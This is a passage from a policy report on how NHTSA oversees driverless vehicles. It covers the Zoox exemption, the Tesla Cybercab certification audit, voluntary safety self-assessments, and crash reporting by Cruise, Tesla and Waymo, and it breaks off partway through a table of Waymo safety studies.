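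Zoox did not concede the legal point, but it requested the exemption "in order to resolve this matter", on the understanding that its robotaxis could stay on public roads while NHTSA considered the request. It expected a grant to end the audit. NHTSA granted the exemption 60 days later, on August 4, 2025, and announced at the same time that it was closing the audit. Zoox had certified the robotaxis 37 months earlier, and they had run for about 29 of those months while NHTSA disputed the certification.

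Zoox had few better options for most of that time. Its exemption came from NHTSA's program for research and demonstration vehicles under section 30114(a) of the Safety Act, which NHTSA had historically used for vehicles made abroad, such as shuttles. Until April 2025, an American robotaxi maker could seek only a commercial exemption, and NHTSA had granted just one of those for a driverless vehicle. In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) noted that the statute does not restrict a vehicle's country of origin. The agency was still writing procedures for American vehicles, so it decided Zoox's request individually.

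The certificate had come with no special conditions. The exemption came with 28, and NHTSA wrote several of them to be quite exacting:

- Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had filed a month of data and met with NHTSA.
- The vehicles had to stay at or below 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in the county around Las Vegas, and could not run in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke.
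- Zoox had to report a crash or injury within one business day, and within five if a vehicle sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help.
- Every month it had to list each unplanned shutdown of the driving system, each loss of connection longer than 15 seconds and each instance of hard braking, along with the miles every vehicle had driven.

Zoox also had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied with federal standards, and display notices that they were exempt. This was the closest NHTSA came to publicly judging Zoox's self-certification. Its announcement mentioned no violation or penalty.

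None of the exemption's 28 conditions required a pedal, a mirror or a wiper, so the exemption did not reduce any danger the missing parts posed. If they posed none, NHTSA had spent 29 months disputing a breach that put nobody at risk. NHTSA eventually got information about the robotaxi's driving, which the standards do not cover. The dispute over the pedal gave it the leverage to ask for that information, which would already have been useful in 2023.

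### The Cybercab: an audit on the first day

*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Zoox, which asked for permission, with Tesla, which certified itself, in its headline. That is accurate for 2026, but Zoox also certified itself in 2022. The two cases differ more in speed and scale than in approach.

NHTSA opened Audit Query 26002 on the day paid rides began. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), gives an estimated population of 1,000 vehicles, though Tesla had put only a small number into service. Tesla had told the agency that it had certified the cars and planned to add more vehicles and locations. WardsAuto reported in September that Tesla had not applied for a commercial exemption.

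On September 10 the agency followed up with a Special Order containing 21 requests. Lambert (2026) explains in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that a Special Order is a legal demand, while an audit query is a request for information. A Tesla officer had to swear that the company had searched its files diligently and that its answers were complete and correct.

Under NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), the fine is up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. Press reports emphasized the maximum, but at the daily rate the fine for a single failure would take more than 13 years to reach it. The fine is for failing to answer the order fully or truthfully, not for issuing a false certificate. The criminal penalty is probably the more serious threat, since anyone who falsifies or withholds information may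 face up to 15 years in prison.

Most of the questions concern equipment that Google had asked about a decade earlier. NHTSA asks how Tesla met the foot-control rule, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. It also asks whether the Cybercab has inside and outside mirrors "of unit magnification", which show objects at their true size, and whether its rear-view image meets the standard. Tesla must justify any decision that parts of the rear visibility standard do not apply. NHTSA also asks whether the turn signal cancels when the steering wheel turns, although the Cybercab has no steering wheel.

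NHTSA described the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, which leaves open the possibility that Tesla attaches a steering wheel and pedals for some purposes and then removes them. With those parts on, the car might literally have a foot control. NHTSA therefore also asks whether a person can drive the car this way, whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify compliance with any standard, and how removing them fits with the Safety Act's ban on making required safety equipment inoperative. If the method were lawful, a maker could attach a pedal to certify a car and then remove it, which would make the rule ineffective.

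Two further requests concern what Tesla knew. The company must hand over any information suggesting that the cars do not comply, including results from tests it had dismissed as invalid. It must also list every requirement for passenger cars that it considers inapplicable, and explain why. The law forbids a certificate that a careful maker would have reason to know is false, so a test that Tesla dismissed could matter as much as one it counted as a failure.

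Because the audit concerns the certificate, NHTSA handles complaints about Tesla's driving separately, along with its audit of the company's late crash reports. In September the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition.

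Tesla had until September 30 to answer the Special Order. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. The public version of Tesla's response is one sentence, which Rivers quoted: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

Meanwhile, Tesla was preparing to sell the Cybercab. On an October 21 earnings call, Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, said that every Cybercab built so far was going into the company's own fleet and that customers would get some by the end of the year (Hogan, *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*). In November Tesla opened orders at $29,990, plus a $299 monthly subscription (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). On December 3 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders that the company would sell "a few" that month and more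 in 2027. Owners will not be able to free a stuck car themselves at first because Tesla has not finished the software for it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla's staff currently do it remotely.

The audit matters more if Tesla sells Cybercabs to private buyers. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab does not comply while Tesla still owns all of them, Tesla can park its fleet. Once other people own the cars, Tesla has to repair them, replace them or refund the price, and it is hard to add a brake pedal to a car designed without one. Zoox's commercial exemption bars it from selling its vehicles to the public, so for now Zoox is under a stricter limit than Tesla, which never applied for an exemption.

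### The argument for "inapplicable"

Because Tesla has kept its reasons confidential, outsiders can only reconstruct them from Google's and Zoox's arguments, NHTSA's questions and press accounts. According to Gear Live's (2026) summary, Tesla holds that a rule about brake pedals cannot apply to a car without one. Stated that way, the argument is too broad, because it would also let a maker avoid the seat belt rules by leaving out the seat belts.

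A better version of the argument starts from the purpose of each rule. Congress required compliance with applicable standards, so someone has to decide which ones apply, and under self-certification the maker decides first. The foot control is required so that a driver can work the brakes. NHTSA's regulations define the driver as an occupant behind the steering controls, and the Cybercab has no such occupant, so the requirement has no purpose there. Seat belts still have a purpose because the car carries passengers. A pedal might even do harm if a passenger stepped on it in fast traffic, which was Google's worry about leaving controls in the car.

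NHTSA has provided some of the support for this reading. In 2016 it accepted that the standards date from a time when every car had a human driver, that a self-driving system needs no driver's seat, and that some other requirements might be unnecessary. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the foot control requirement for this kind of car. Tesla could fairly add that the agency took more than ten years to propose a solution after identifying the problem in February 2016.

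### NHTSA's answer

The foot-control rule does not mention a driver. It states how the brakes must work and belongs to a standard that NHTSA's regulations apply to passenger cars. On this reading, "applicable" refers to the type of vehicle, and the Cybercab is a passenger car regardless of who or what drives it. Request 10 in the Special Order appears to rest on this view, since it asks Tesla to list requirements that the regulations "state" apply to passenger cars but that Tesla contends do not apply to its own cars.

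The argument from purpose also gives the maker a lot of discretion. Under Tesla's reading, a company with money at stake would decide in private what a rule is for and whether its car serves that purpose in another way. The pedal is a relatively easy case. The rear-view image is harder because it helps protect a child standing behind a reversing car. The child still needs that protection when software does the reversing, so the maker has to show that its sensors would detect the child at least as well as a driver looking at a screen would. That is a question of fact, and NHTSA had no test for it in 2016.

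Congress has already provided the exemption process as a way to judge such claims. If makers could simply declare that a requirement didn't apply, few would seek an exemption.

Finally, Tesla would find it hard to say that it had no reason to know of the problem with the "inapplicable" reading. Google proposed that reading in 2015, and NHTSA did not adopt it. The agency limited its 2016 letter to Google's design, so the letter does not bind Tesla, but a careful maker would have read it. Tesla also had the example of Zoox, which had to take down its compliance statements a year before the Cybercab carried its first paying passenger.

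NHTSA has the better argument on the foot control. To win there, Tesla would have to persuade a court to read an unwritten exception into a short, clear sentence, which a court might do if it cared more about the rule's purpose. Tesla has a better chance on mirrors and displays, where NHTSA accepted that the system could be the driver and objected mainly that the agency could not test whether the car complied. But the car must meet every standard, so Tesla needs to be right about all of them. If Tesla relied on temporary pedals, it has a different defense, that the rule applies and the car met it. It could hardly use both defenses for the same rule.

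### A rule that may change before the audit ends

NHTSA's proposal on brakes would remove the foot-control requirement at the center of both disputes. Makers would show through alternative tests that their cars can stop within the same distances, EVWire reported. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not issued a final rule or announced a finding on the Cybercab. The brake proposal is one of eight amendments in progress, and in September NHTSA said it looked forward to finishing them "in the coming months".

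Tesla can cite the proposal as evidence that NHTSA itself sees no need for a pedal in a car like the Cybercab. NHTSA can reply that it would not need to amend the rule if the rule did not already apply to such cars.

The amendment would not automatically clear the cars Tesla has already built. As NHTSA explained to Google, makers certify to the standards in effect on the date of manufacture. A Cybercab built the day before the change could therefore be illegal even though an identical one built the day after was legal. NHTSA could still enforce the old rule against the older car, but it would be tempted to settle, because it would have to explain why it was penalizing a company for leaving out a part it had just decided was unnecessary.

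A company that expects a rule to disappear therefore has some reason to certify now and wait. NHTSA took 29 months to close the Zoox audit. At that pace, the Cybercab audit would last until February 2029, probably long after the new brake rule takes effect. NHTSA could reduce this incentive by deciding the case quickly. Delaying the amendment would be worse, because it would keep the old rule in force mainly to preserve an enforcement case.

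Tesla could also ask for an exemption, as Zoox did. Under the July 2026 rule change, even the existing Cybercabs could qualify. But the cap, and perhaps a ban on public sales like the one imposed on Zoox, would disrupt Tesla's sales plans, so it has little reason to apply unless NHTSA looks likely to rule against it.

### How quickly NHTSA acted, and what outsiders can see

NHTSA moved much faster against Tesla than against Zoox. It opened the audit on the first day of service and set a deadline 57 days later for sworn answers. It didn't have to wait for a crash, because the missing steering wheel was plain to see and there was already a certificate to question.

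Opening an audit does not take a car off the road, and three months later Tesla was still running the Cybercab and taking orders for it. NHTSA might have been able to start sooner, because the Safety Act also forbids making a noncompliant car for sale, and Tesla had begun production in February, according to EVWire. By the time the agency asked its first formal question, there were about 1,000 cars. Zoox's demonstration exemption, by contrast, had started with a limit of 50 on the road at a time.

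The public can see less of an audit than of an exemption petition. NHTSA published Zoox's letter of June 2025 but withheld all the attachments and blacked out parts of its own conditions, including some on remote operation. In Tesla's case, the public can read the questions but none of the answers. Some secrecy is reasonable, because test data and engineering drawings have commercial value, but it is much harder to see why a company's reading of a public regulation should be a trade secret. NHTSA can reject a claim of confidentiality. If it released only the legal part of Tesla's answers, other makers could at least find out which rules Tesla thinks it doesn't have to follow.

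Those makers also have no formal NHTSA finding on whether a company may lawfully certify a car without a brake pedal. The agency closed the Zoox audit with an exemption and has not decided the Cybercab one.

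## Voluntary safety reports: who published them and what they contained

Most robotaxi companies have never had to explain publicly how their software drives. Since 2017, NHTSA has invited them to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment describing how they address safety. It can cover driving behavior, which the federal standards leave out. Each company decides what to include and how long to keep it online.

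### The invitation of 2017

In September 2017 NHTSA released the guidance that introduced these documents, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, subtitled *A Vision for Safety*. It covers systems that do all the driving under at least some conditions, and names 12 "safety elements" that developers should consider before putting such a system on the road. NHTSA described it as "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". In a 2025 filing, NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency estimated how many hours a company needs to write about each element:

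| Element | What NHTSA encouraged companies to consider | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | A structured design process, with hazard analysis and backups | 30 |
| Operating domain | The roads, areas, speeds and weather the system can handle | 25 |
| Detection and response | Reactions to other road users, emergency vehicles and roadworks | 45 |
| Fallback | How the car reaches a safe state when something fails | 90 |
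| Validation | Simulation, track tests and road tests | 90 |
| Human-machine interface | What the car tells passengers, drivers and people outside | 25 |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks and other vulnerabilities | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | Protection of people inside and outside the car in a crash | 25 |
| Behavior after a crash | Cutting power, or moving out of traffic | 25 |
| Data recording | Data good enough to reconstruct a crash | 90 |
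| Education and training | What staff, dealers and buyers need to know | 45 |
| Laws | How the system follows traffic law, and when it may break it | 85 |

The list covers most of what people would want to know about a driverless car, but NHTSA asked for little on each element. It encouraged companies to state either that they had considered the element or that it did not apply. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, which uses crashworthiness as its example, asks for a "summary" of simulations, physical tests and benchmarks. NHTSA also told companies to be concise and to leave out confidential business information. A reader would therefore learn what kind of tests a company ran, but not necessarily how the car performed in them.

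NHTSA's previous policy, from 2016, had also covered privacy, data sharing and ethics. In *CEI Submits Comments on New Automated Driving System Federal Guidance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applauded NHTSA for dropping these "confusing and/or counterproductive elements".

Companies publish the self-assessments on their own websites, and NHTSA links to them from an online index. NHTSA warns on the index page, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, that inclusion "does not constitute Federal endorsement or approval". Its staff read the reports but do not review or approve them, and have used them as a starting point for research meetings with developers. In the 2025 filing, NHTSA estimated that companies would spend 2,400 hours writing four reports a year, and that one official would spend about an hour on each, at a total cost to the government of $256.24.

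State officials may also read the reports. NHTSA wrote in the filing that states with a permit system review them before issuing a permit. It was more cautious in its Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), writing that some states "may consider" them. In 2017 it had urged states not to write the guidance into their own laws.

### Who published

Waymo, Ford and GM published first. Williams, then a senior research official at NHTSA, counted 16 reports in June 2019, two of them from Mercedes-Benz (*Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments*, 2019). In October 2024 NHTSA listed 59 companies working on automated driving in the United States and found that 27 had published something. Two of the 27 had only a web page and four had broken links, so a reader could open a structured report from 21 of the 59 companies.

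In August 2026 the index had 26 entries, and NHTSA listed nine more whose links it had removed as inactive. Some of those nine companies had closed, such as Argo AI, Ford's former developer, but another, Robomart, is asking NHTSA for an exemption for its delivery vehicle. GM and Ford are still in the index, although both gave up the robotaxis they described in their first reports. Companies are still joining. *Voluntary safety assessment by Einride AB published for cab-less autonomous heavy-duty trucks* (Awan, 2026) reports that Einride released its assessment in March 2026.

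Tesla does not appear in the June 2019 list, the August 2026 index or the nine removed links. It has probably never been listed, but these lists don't prove that, because BMW is also missing from all three and NHTSA posted a report from BMW in 2020. For years Tesla could have said that it sold only driver assistance, which a person has to supervise and which the guidance doesn't cover, but it can't say that about the Cybercab.

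NHTSA needs permission from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, even when companies volunteer it. When it renewed that permission in 2025, it cut its estimate from 20 reports a year to four, which lowered the estimated company time from 12,000 hours to 2,400. NHTSA was correcting a bad forecast, not responding to a drop in interest. Companies had published about three reports a year since 2017, and about four a year in the latest three years.

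NHTSA also wrote that it knew of no company that had updated its full report, but Automotive Fleet reported that Ford had issued an updated version of its 2018 report. NHTSA's figures suggest that other companies did the same. The agency dated only two of the 27 reports to 2018 or 2019, although 16 were available by June 2019 and ten of those still had an entry in August 2026. Most likely, some companies had replaced their reports and NHTSA recorded the newer dates. Since NHTSA only links to the companies' websites, it doesn't have to keep a copy of what a company promised before it changed its report.

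### What a reader could check

Most published accounts of what the reports contained are informal. Ensar Becic, an investigator at the National Transportation Safety Board, found that some had "a good amount of detail while others, frankly, read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Williams was more positive about the scheme but also noted that some companies took "a more basic approach" while others discussed each element at length. Neither scored the reports against common criteria, so their remarks don't show how many lacked detail.

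The operating domain should be the easiest element to check, because anyone can see where a car drives. Traffic Technology Today compared the reports from Waymo, Ford and GM, the only three published at the time. All three companies planned robotaxis that would stay within a mapped part of a city, drive on streets with speeds under 40 mph, and keep off highways at first. A resident who saw one of these cars on a highway would know that the company had changed its plans or something had gone wrong.

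BMW's 2020 report described a different product, a private car that drives itself on highways until it asks the driver to take over. Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* judged it one of the most thorough reports up to then. BMW limited the system to highways with controlled access, which a reader can check, and to times when "weather and environmental conditions allow the vehicle's sensors to operate without impairment". The second condition is close to circular, since only BMW knows when its sensors are impaired, and a reader can't tell from it whether the system would run in heavy rain at night. NHTSA's conditions for Zoox's demonstration exemption were more specific and named the kinds of weather that ruled out driving.

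BMW was equally vague about the handover. Its report gave the driver "several seconds" to take over, without specifying how many. At 100 km/h a car covers about 85 meters in three seconds and 280 meters in ten, so the exact time matters a great deal in judging whether a driver who has been reading email can respond in time. BMW acknowledged that it needed more studies with drivers, and the Eno Center noted that no other company had specified a handover procedure either.

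Fallback was one of the three elements to which NHTSA assigned the most hours. Williams set passages from four reports side by side without naming the companies:

- One company wrote that after a collision or a critical fault its car would switch on the hazard lights, sound the horn, hold the steering in its last position and slow at a constant rate until it stopped.
- Another wrote that its car would slow down, or pull over and stop, "as appropriate".
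- A third wrote that its cars would note minor faults for later repair, and for serious ones would stop a short distance ahead, on the shoulder or at once.
- The fourth wrote that its computer constantly calculates several safe paths, so that a car that lost a sensor could pull over along a path worked out before the failure.

The first passage is the most useful because a reader can find a weakness in it. If the fault occurs just as the road begins to bend, a car that holds its steering will presumably leave its lane. An engineer could ask the company about that or test it on a track, but could not test the phrase "as appropriate." All four passages describe designs without stating how hard the car brakes, how often it has had to stop this way or how often the maneuver failed, so a reader has to trust that the cars behave as designed.

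### The Uber crash and the Safety Board

On March 18, 2018, six months after NHTSA published the guidance, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a backup driver on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the probable cause was the backup driver's failure to watch the road. She had been "visually distracted throughout the trip", according to Nation Thailand.

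The Board also blamed Uber for assessing its risks inadequately and supervising its backup drivers poorly. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Uber's managers could review the drivers' behavior afterward but rarely did, and that Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car.

Uber had not published a self-assessment before the crash, though the index listed one by June 2019. An earlier report might not have helped much. NHTSA's guidance encouraged companies to consider monitoring whether drivers were paying attention, and Uber could have truthfully written that it had a way to check on its drivers. The problem would have come out only if someone had asked how often its managers used it, and nobody at NHTSA was responsible for checking this.

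According to a letter from NHTSA (2020), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked NHTSA to require a self-assessment from every company testing automated driving on public roads (recommendation H-19-47). The NTSB also asked NHTSA to evaluate the reports continually and determine whether each company had appropriate safeguards, including monitoring of the backup driver (H-19-48). In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the NTSB judged that the existing reports had "very limited benefit" because they were voluntary and NHTSA did not evaluate them.

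The Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, must answer the Board's recommendations in writing but does not have to adopt them. The Eno Center for Transportation points out that federal agencies must weigh costs against benefits before issuing a safety regulation, while the Board can recommend one without doing so. NHTSA listed mandatory reporting or disclosure as an option in its 2020 notice on automated driving, but did not adopt it for self-assessments.

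In 2024, when NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the scheme, Jennifer Homendy, who by then chaired the Board, replied that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". NHTSA answered that the self-assessments were voluntary under the 2017 guidance, that it was not revising the guidance, and that the reports were "not subject to federal approval". This argument is circular, because NHTSA wrote the guidance and could have revised it at any time in the five years since the Board's recommendations, though a routine paperwork renewal was perhaps the wrong place to change policy. In its notice, NHTSA called the recommendations "open" and promised to keep discussing them.

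Uber's former unit, by contrast, has carried out the Board's recommendation that it finish building a safety management system. The Board closed the recommendation in April 2024, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### AV STEP

NHTSA's most serious attempt to add a review to voluntary reporting was AV STEP, a program it proposed in January 2025. Companies could have joined whether their vehicles met federal standards or needed exemptions, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Participants would have had to report to NHTSA, disclose information to the public, and have an independent assessor examine their safety work. In return, they might have received exemptions from those standards.

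NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, because it expected few companies to take part. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes several of the comments behind that conclusion. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, thought the reporting burden was highly likely to "outweigh the benefit of program participation" for most companies. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the program to be mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and how much oversight to leave to the states.

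Auto Innovators, the carmakers' association, has supported "encouraging transparency through voluntary reporting". AV STEP was also voluntary, but it would have required participating companies to let others examine their work. The industry's support for voluntary reporting seems to depend on it requiring little of companies.

Companies also had little reason to join AV STEP. A company like Waymo, which needs no exemption, would have taken on reporting duties and gained at most some public trust. A company that needed an exemption could use the faster process that NHTSA announced five months after it proposed AV STEP. Zoox had accepted close supervision to settle the dispute over its certificate, but NHTSA had no similar leverage over most of the companies it wanted in the program.

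### The arguments for and against

Supporters can fairly say that the reports are cheap. NHTSA estimates that one costs about $70,600 to write, which is trivial for a company that runs a robotaxi fleet. The only rewards NHTSA gave companies for publishing were a place in the index and some praise, as in *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*, so fewer companies would probably have published if the reports had cost more.

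The reports also gave the public some early information. Ford and GM described robotaxis that they expected to launch in 2021, and GM disclosed that it wanted to build cars without human controls. But Uber did not publish a report before it began testing, although NHTSA encouraged companies to do so. Zoox had a report in the index by June 2019, yet six years later NHTSA still needed months to collect information for the company's commercial exemption, which suggests that even a regulator learned little from the reports.

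The hope that the reports would lead the industry to shared safety norms has mostly failed. Companies did adopt the same 12 headings, and BMW even put "sharing" back into the one on data recording. But in 2026 the Congressional Research Service still found no consensus on how to assess an automated driving system. Emergency scenes are one example. In 2017 NHTSA encouraged developers to make sure their systems could handle emergency vehicles and first responders directing traffic. In July 2026 it announced "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. A company could have reported that it had considered the problem without having solved it.

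Critics have good reason to object that companies choose whether to take part. Fewer than half of the 59 companies had published anything by October 2024, and Tesla's absence is an especially serious gap now that it sells rides in the Cybercab. The companies in the index aren't necessarily safer than the rest, though. Uber joined after its car had killed someone, and a company with a good safety record may not see the point of writing a report.

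The reports' lack of comparability is a more serious problem, because it would remain even if every company published one. A reader of all 26 reports could not rank the companies by the quality of their fallback systems or work out how often their cars crash. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to have each company describe how and where it would publish its crashes and its exposure (chiefly the miles its cars had driven), beyond the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. Outsiders could then have checked a company's claims against its record. NHTSA called the analysis valuable but left the self-assessments unchanged, again because it was not revising the guidance.

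A company also faces no penalty for not publishing a report or for taking one down. Making the reports compulsory would fix this, but on its own it would probably produce more reports that read like marketing brochures. The Board was right to recommend that the reports be evaluated as well. Evaluation would cost more, because NHTSA would need engineers to read the reports and ask questions, and some idea of what a good answer looks like.

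NHTSA has since begun to revise the guidance. In *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, a notice from the summer of 2026, the agency said it would release new drafts one chapter at a time and take comments for a year before combining them. The 2017 text will therefore probably remain in place until at least the summer of 2027, almost ten years after NHTSA promised to update it regularly.

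## Crash reports, recalls and miles driven: what deployment itself has shown

Since June 2021, companies that run driverless cars have had to tell NHTSA when the cars crash, whether or not they publish a safety self-assessment. The reports give outsiders a count of crashes for each company. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive, so outsiders can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Recalls provide further evidence, because a company has to describe the fault it is fixing.

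### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's existing reporting rules were of little use for automated driving. Carmakers reported deaths and injuries every three months, but only if someone had alleged a defect, and the reports did not show which cars had automation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) kept those rules and added a direct requirement to report crashes. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms, software developers and ride services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Private owners and dealers do not have to report.

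A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't leave one out because the software handed control back two seconds earlier. A crash can count even if the company's car hits nothing, for example when a robotaxi brakes sharply, another driver swerves into a pole, and someone alleges that the braking contributed. The time allowed for reporting starts when the company receives notice from any source, even a news story it has not verified.

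NHTSA has relaxed the deadlines twice:

| Type of crash | Order of 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | One day, with an update after ten | One day, with an update after ten | Five days |
| Air bag deployment | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | One day | Five days | Five days, for automated driving systems only |
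| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The 2023 version also revised the definition of an "engaged" system (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The definition in the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), includes a failed attempt to switch the system on. The duty to report runs for three years from April 2025, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

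NHTSA expected the latest changes to cut the companies' paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It argued that one-day reports forced companies to keep staff on call over weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also said that most companies contacted the agency directly after a serious crash anyway. The first argument is convincing, but the second relies on companies being candid when they call, and Cruise was not.

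NHTSA also loses some information because of the $1,000 threshold. If a human driver bumps a robotaxi from behind and does $600 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. One such bump means little, but many might show that the company's robotaxis brake in ways other drivers don't expect.

### What the reports leave out

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 40 crashes may therefore be safer than one with four, if it drove many more miles. Zoox had to report its monthly mileage to NHTSA, but only as a condition of its demonstration exemption.

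Companies also differ in how well they detect crashes. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and learns of most impacts almost at once through their sensors and data links. A carmaker whose customers use driver assistance may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. A company's record may therefore look worse if it monitors its cars more closely. The order does not require a company to investigate further once it has filed what it knows.

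Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from their crash reports: the automation version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the narrative of what happened. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of an automated driving system to redact every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. When Tesla lifted the redactions in 2026, most of the 17 crashes turned out not to be the system's fault. But in two of them, a remote employee was driving the car, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported. Both happened in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. It is hard to see what trade secret the redactions protected, and without the narratives a reader would have blamed the software for both crashes.

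The order covers only crashes. A car that passes a stopped school bus, blocks an ambulance or speeds past a school without hitting anyone generates no report.

Even so, the reports help NHTSA find defects. When it began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a supervised system, breaks traffic laws, NHTSA cited 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports filed under the order. Those 14 came from Tesla itself, which could not easily dismiss them.

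### Cruise: a report without the dragging

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

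Several of the published safety self-assessments describe pulling over as a fallback. In the Cruise collision, pulling over caused some of the harm. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would remain stopped after a similar collision.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff in the meetings planned to play the full video rather than describe what happened, but a poor internet connection disrupted it in several meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

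California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked for the complete video. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them.

About a year later, in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept extra reporting requirements for at least two years. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's Public Utilities Commission had separately fined it $112,500. The fines total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business in which GM had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. NHTSA had no permit to suspend, because Cruise's modified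 Bolts had steering wheels and needed no exemption.

The order helped here because it turned an evasive conversation into a written statement that prosecutors could use, but it could not make that statement complete. In NHTSA's data, the crash would have looked like one more injury for which another driver was at fault, because the statement left out the only part of the narrative that showed the software was dangerous.

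### Tesla: reports that came months late

NHTSA opened Audit Query 25002 into Tesla's crash reporting on August 19, 2025. According to the opening summary (NHTSA, 2025), many of the company's reports concerned crashes from several months or more earlier, although most were due within one or five days of notice. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed.

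The agency's letters to Tesla list more than 120 late reports. In October, NHTSA (2025) asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash, which outages had interrupted its data, and whether it had finished searching the "older data" in which it had missed crashes. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that a newspaper had described. This letter replaced one from September, in which NHTSA (2025) had made a broader demand for a list of every reportable crash that owners had told Tesla about but Tesla had not reported. The October letter instead asked how Tesla handles such complaints and which of its data might still be incomplete, questions that are easier to answer and less likely to turn up a specific crash.

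Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. More than a year later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding.

Tesla's explanation may well be true. A broken data link is an ordinary fault, and most of these cars belong to private owners, so Tesla has less control over them than a robotaxi operator has over its fleet. But if reports arrive months late, a company's most recent months look safer than they were. An analyst who downloads the data can't tell whether a month had few crashes or a broken link delayed the reports.

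### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The order does not require companies to report miles driven, but Waymo publishes its mileage, and its researchers have used it in the most detailed comparisons with human drivers so far. They take Waymo's crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA and compare them with police records of human crashes in the same cities, on similar roads and in similar types of vehicle.

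Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the first large comparison, covering 7.1 million driverless miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2024. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* followed from the same group in 2025. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, released by Di Lillo and colleagues in December 2024, used insurance claims instead.

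| Study | Waymo's miles | Compared with | Result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human drivers in the same cities | About 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury | Waymo employees |
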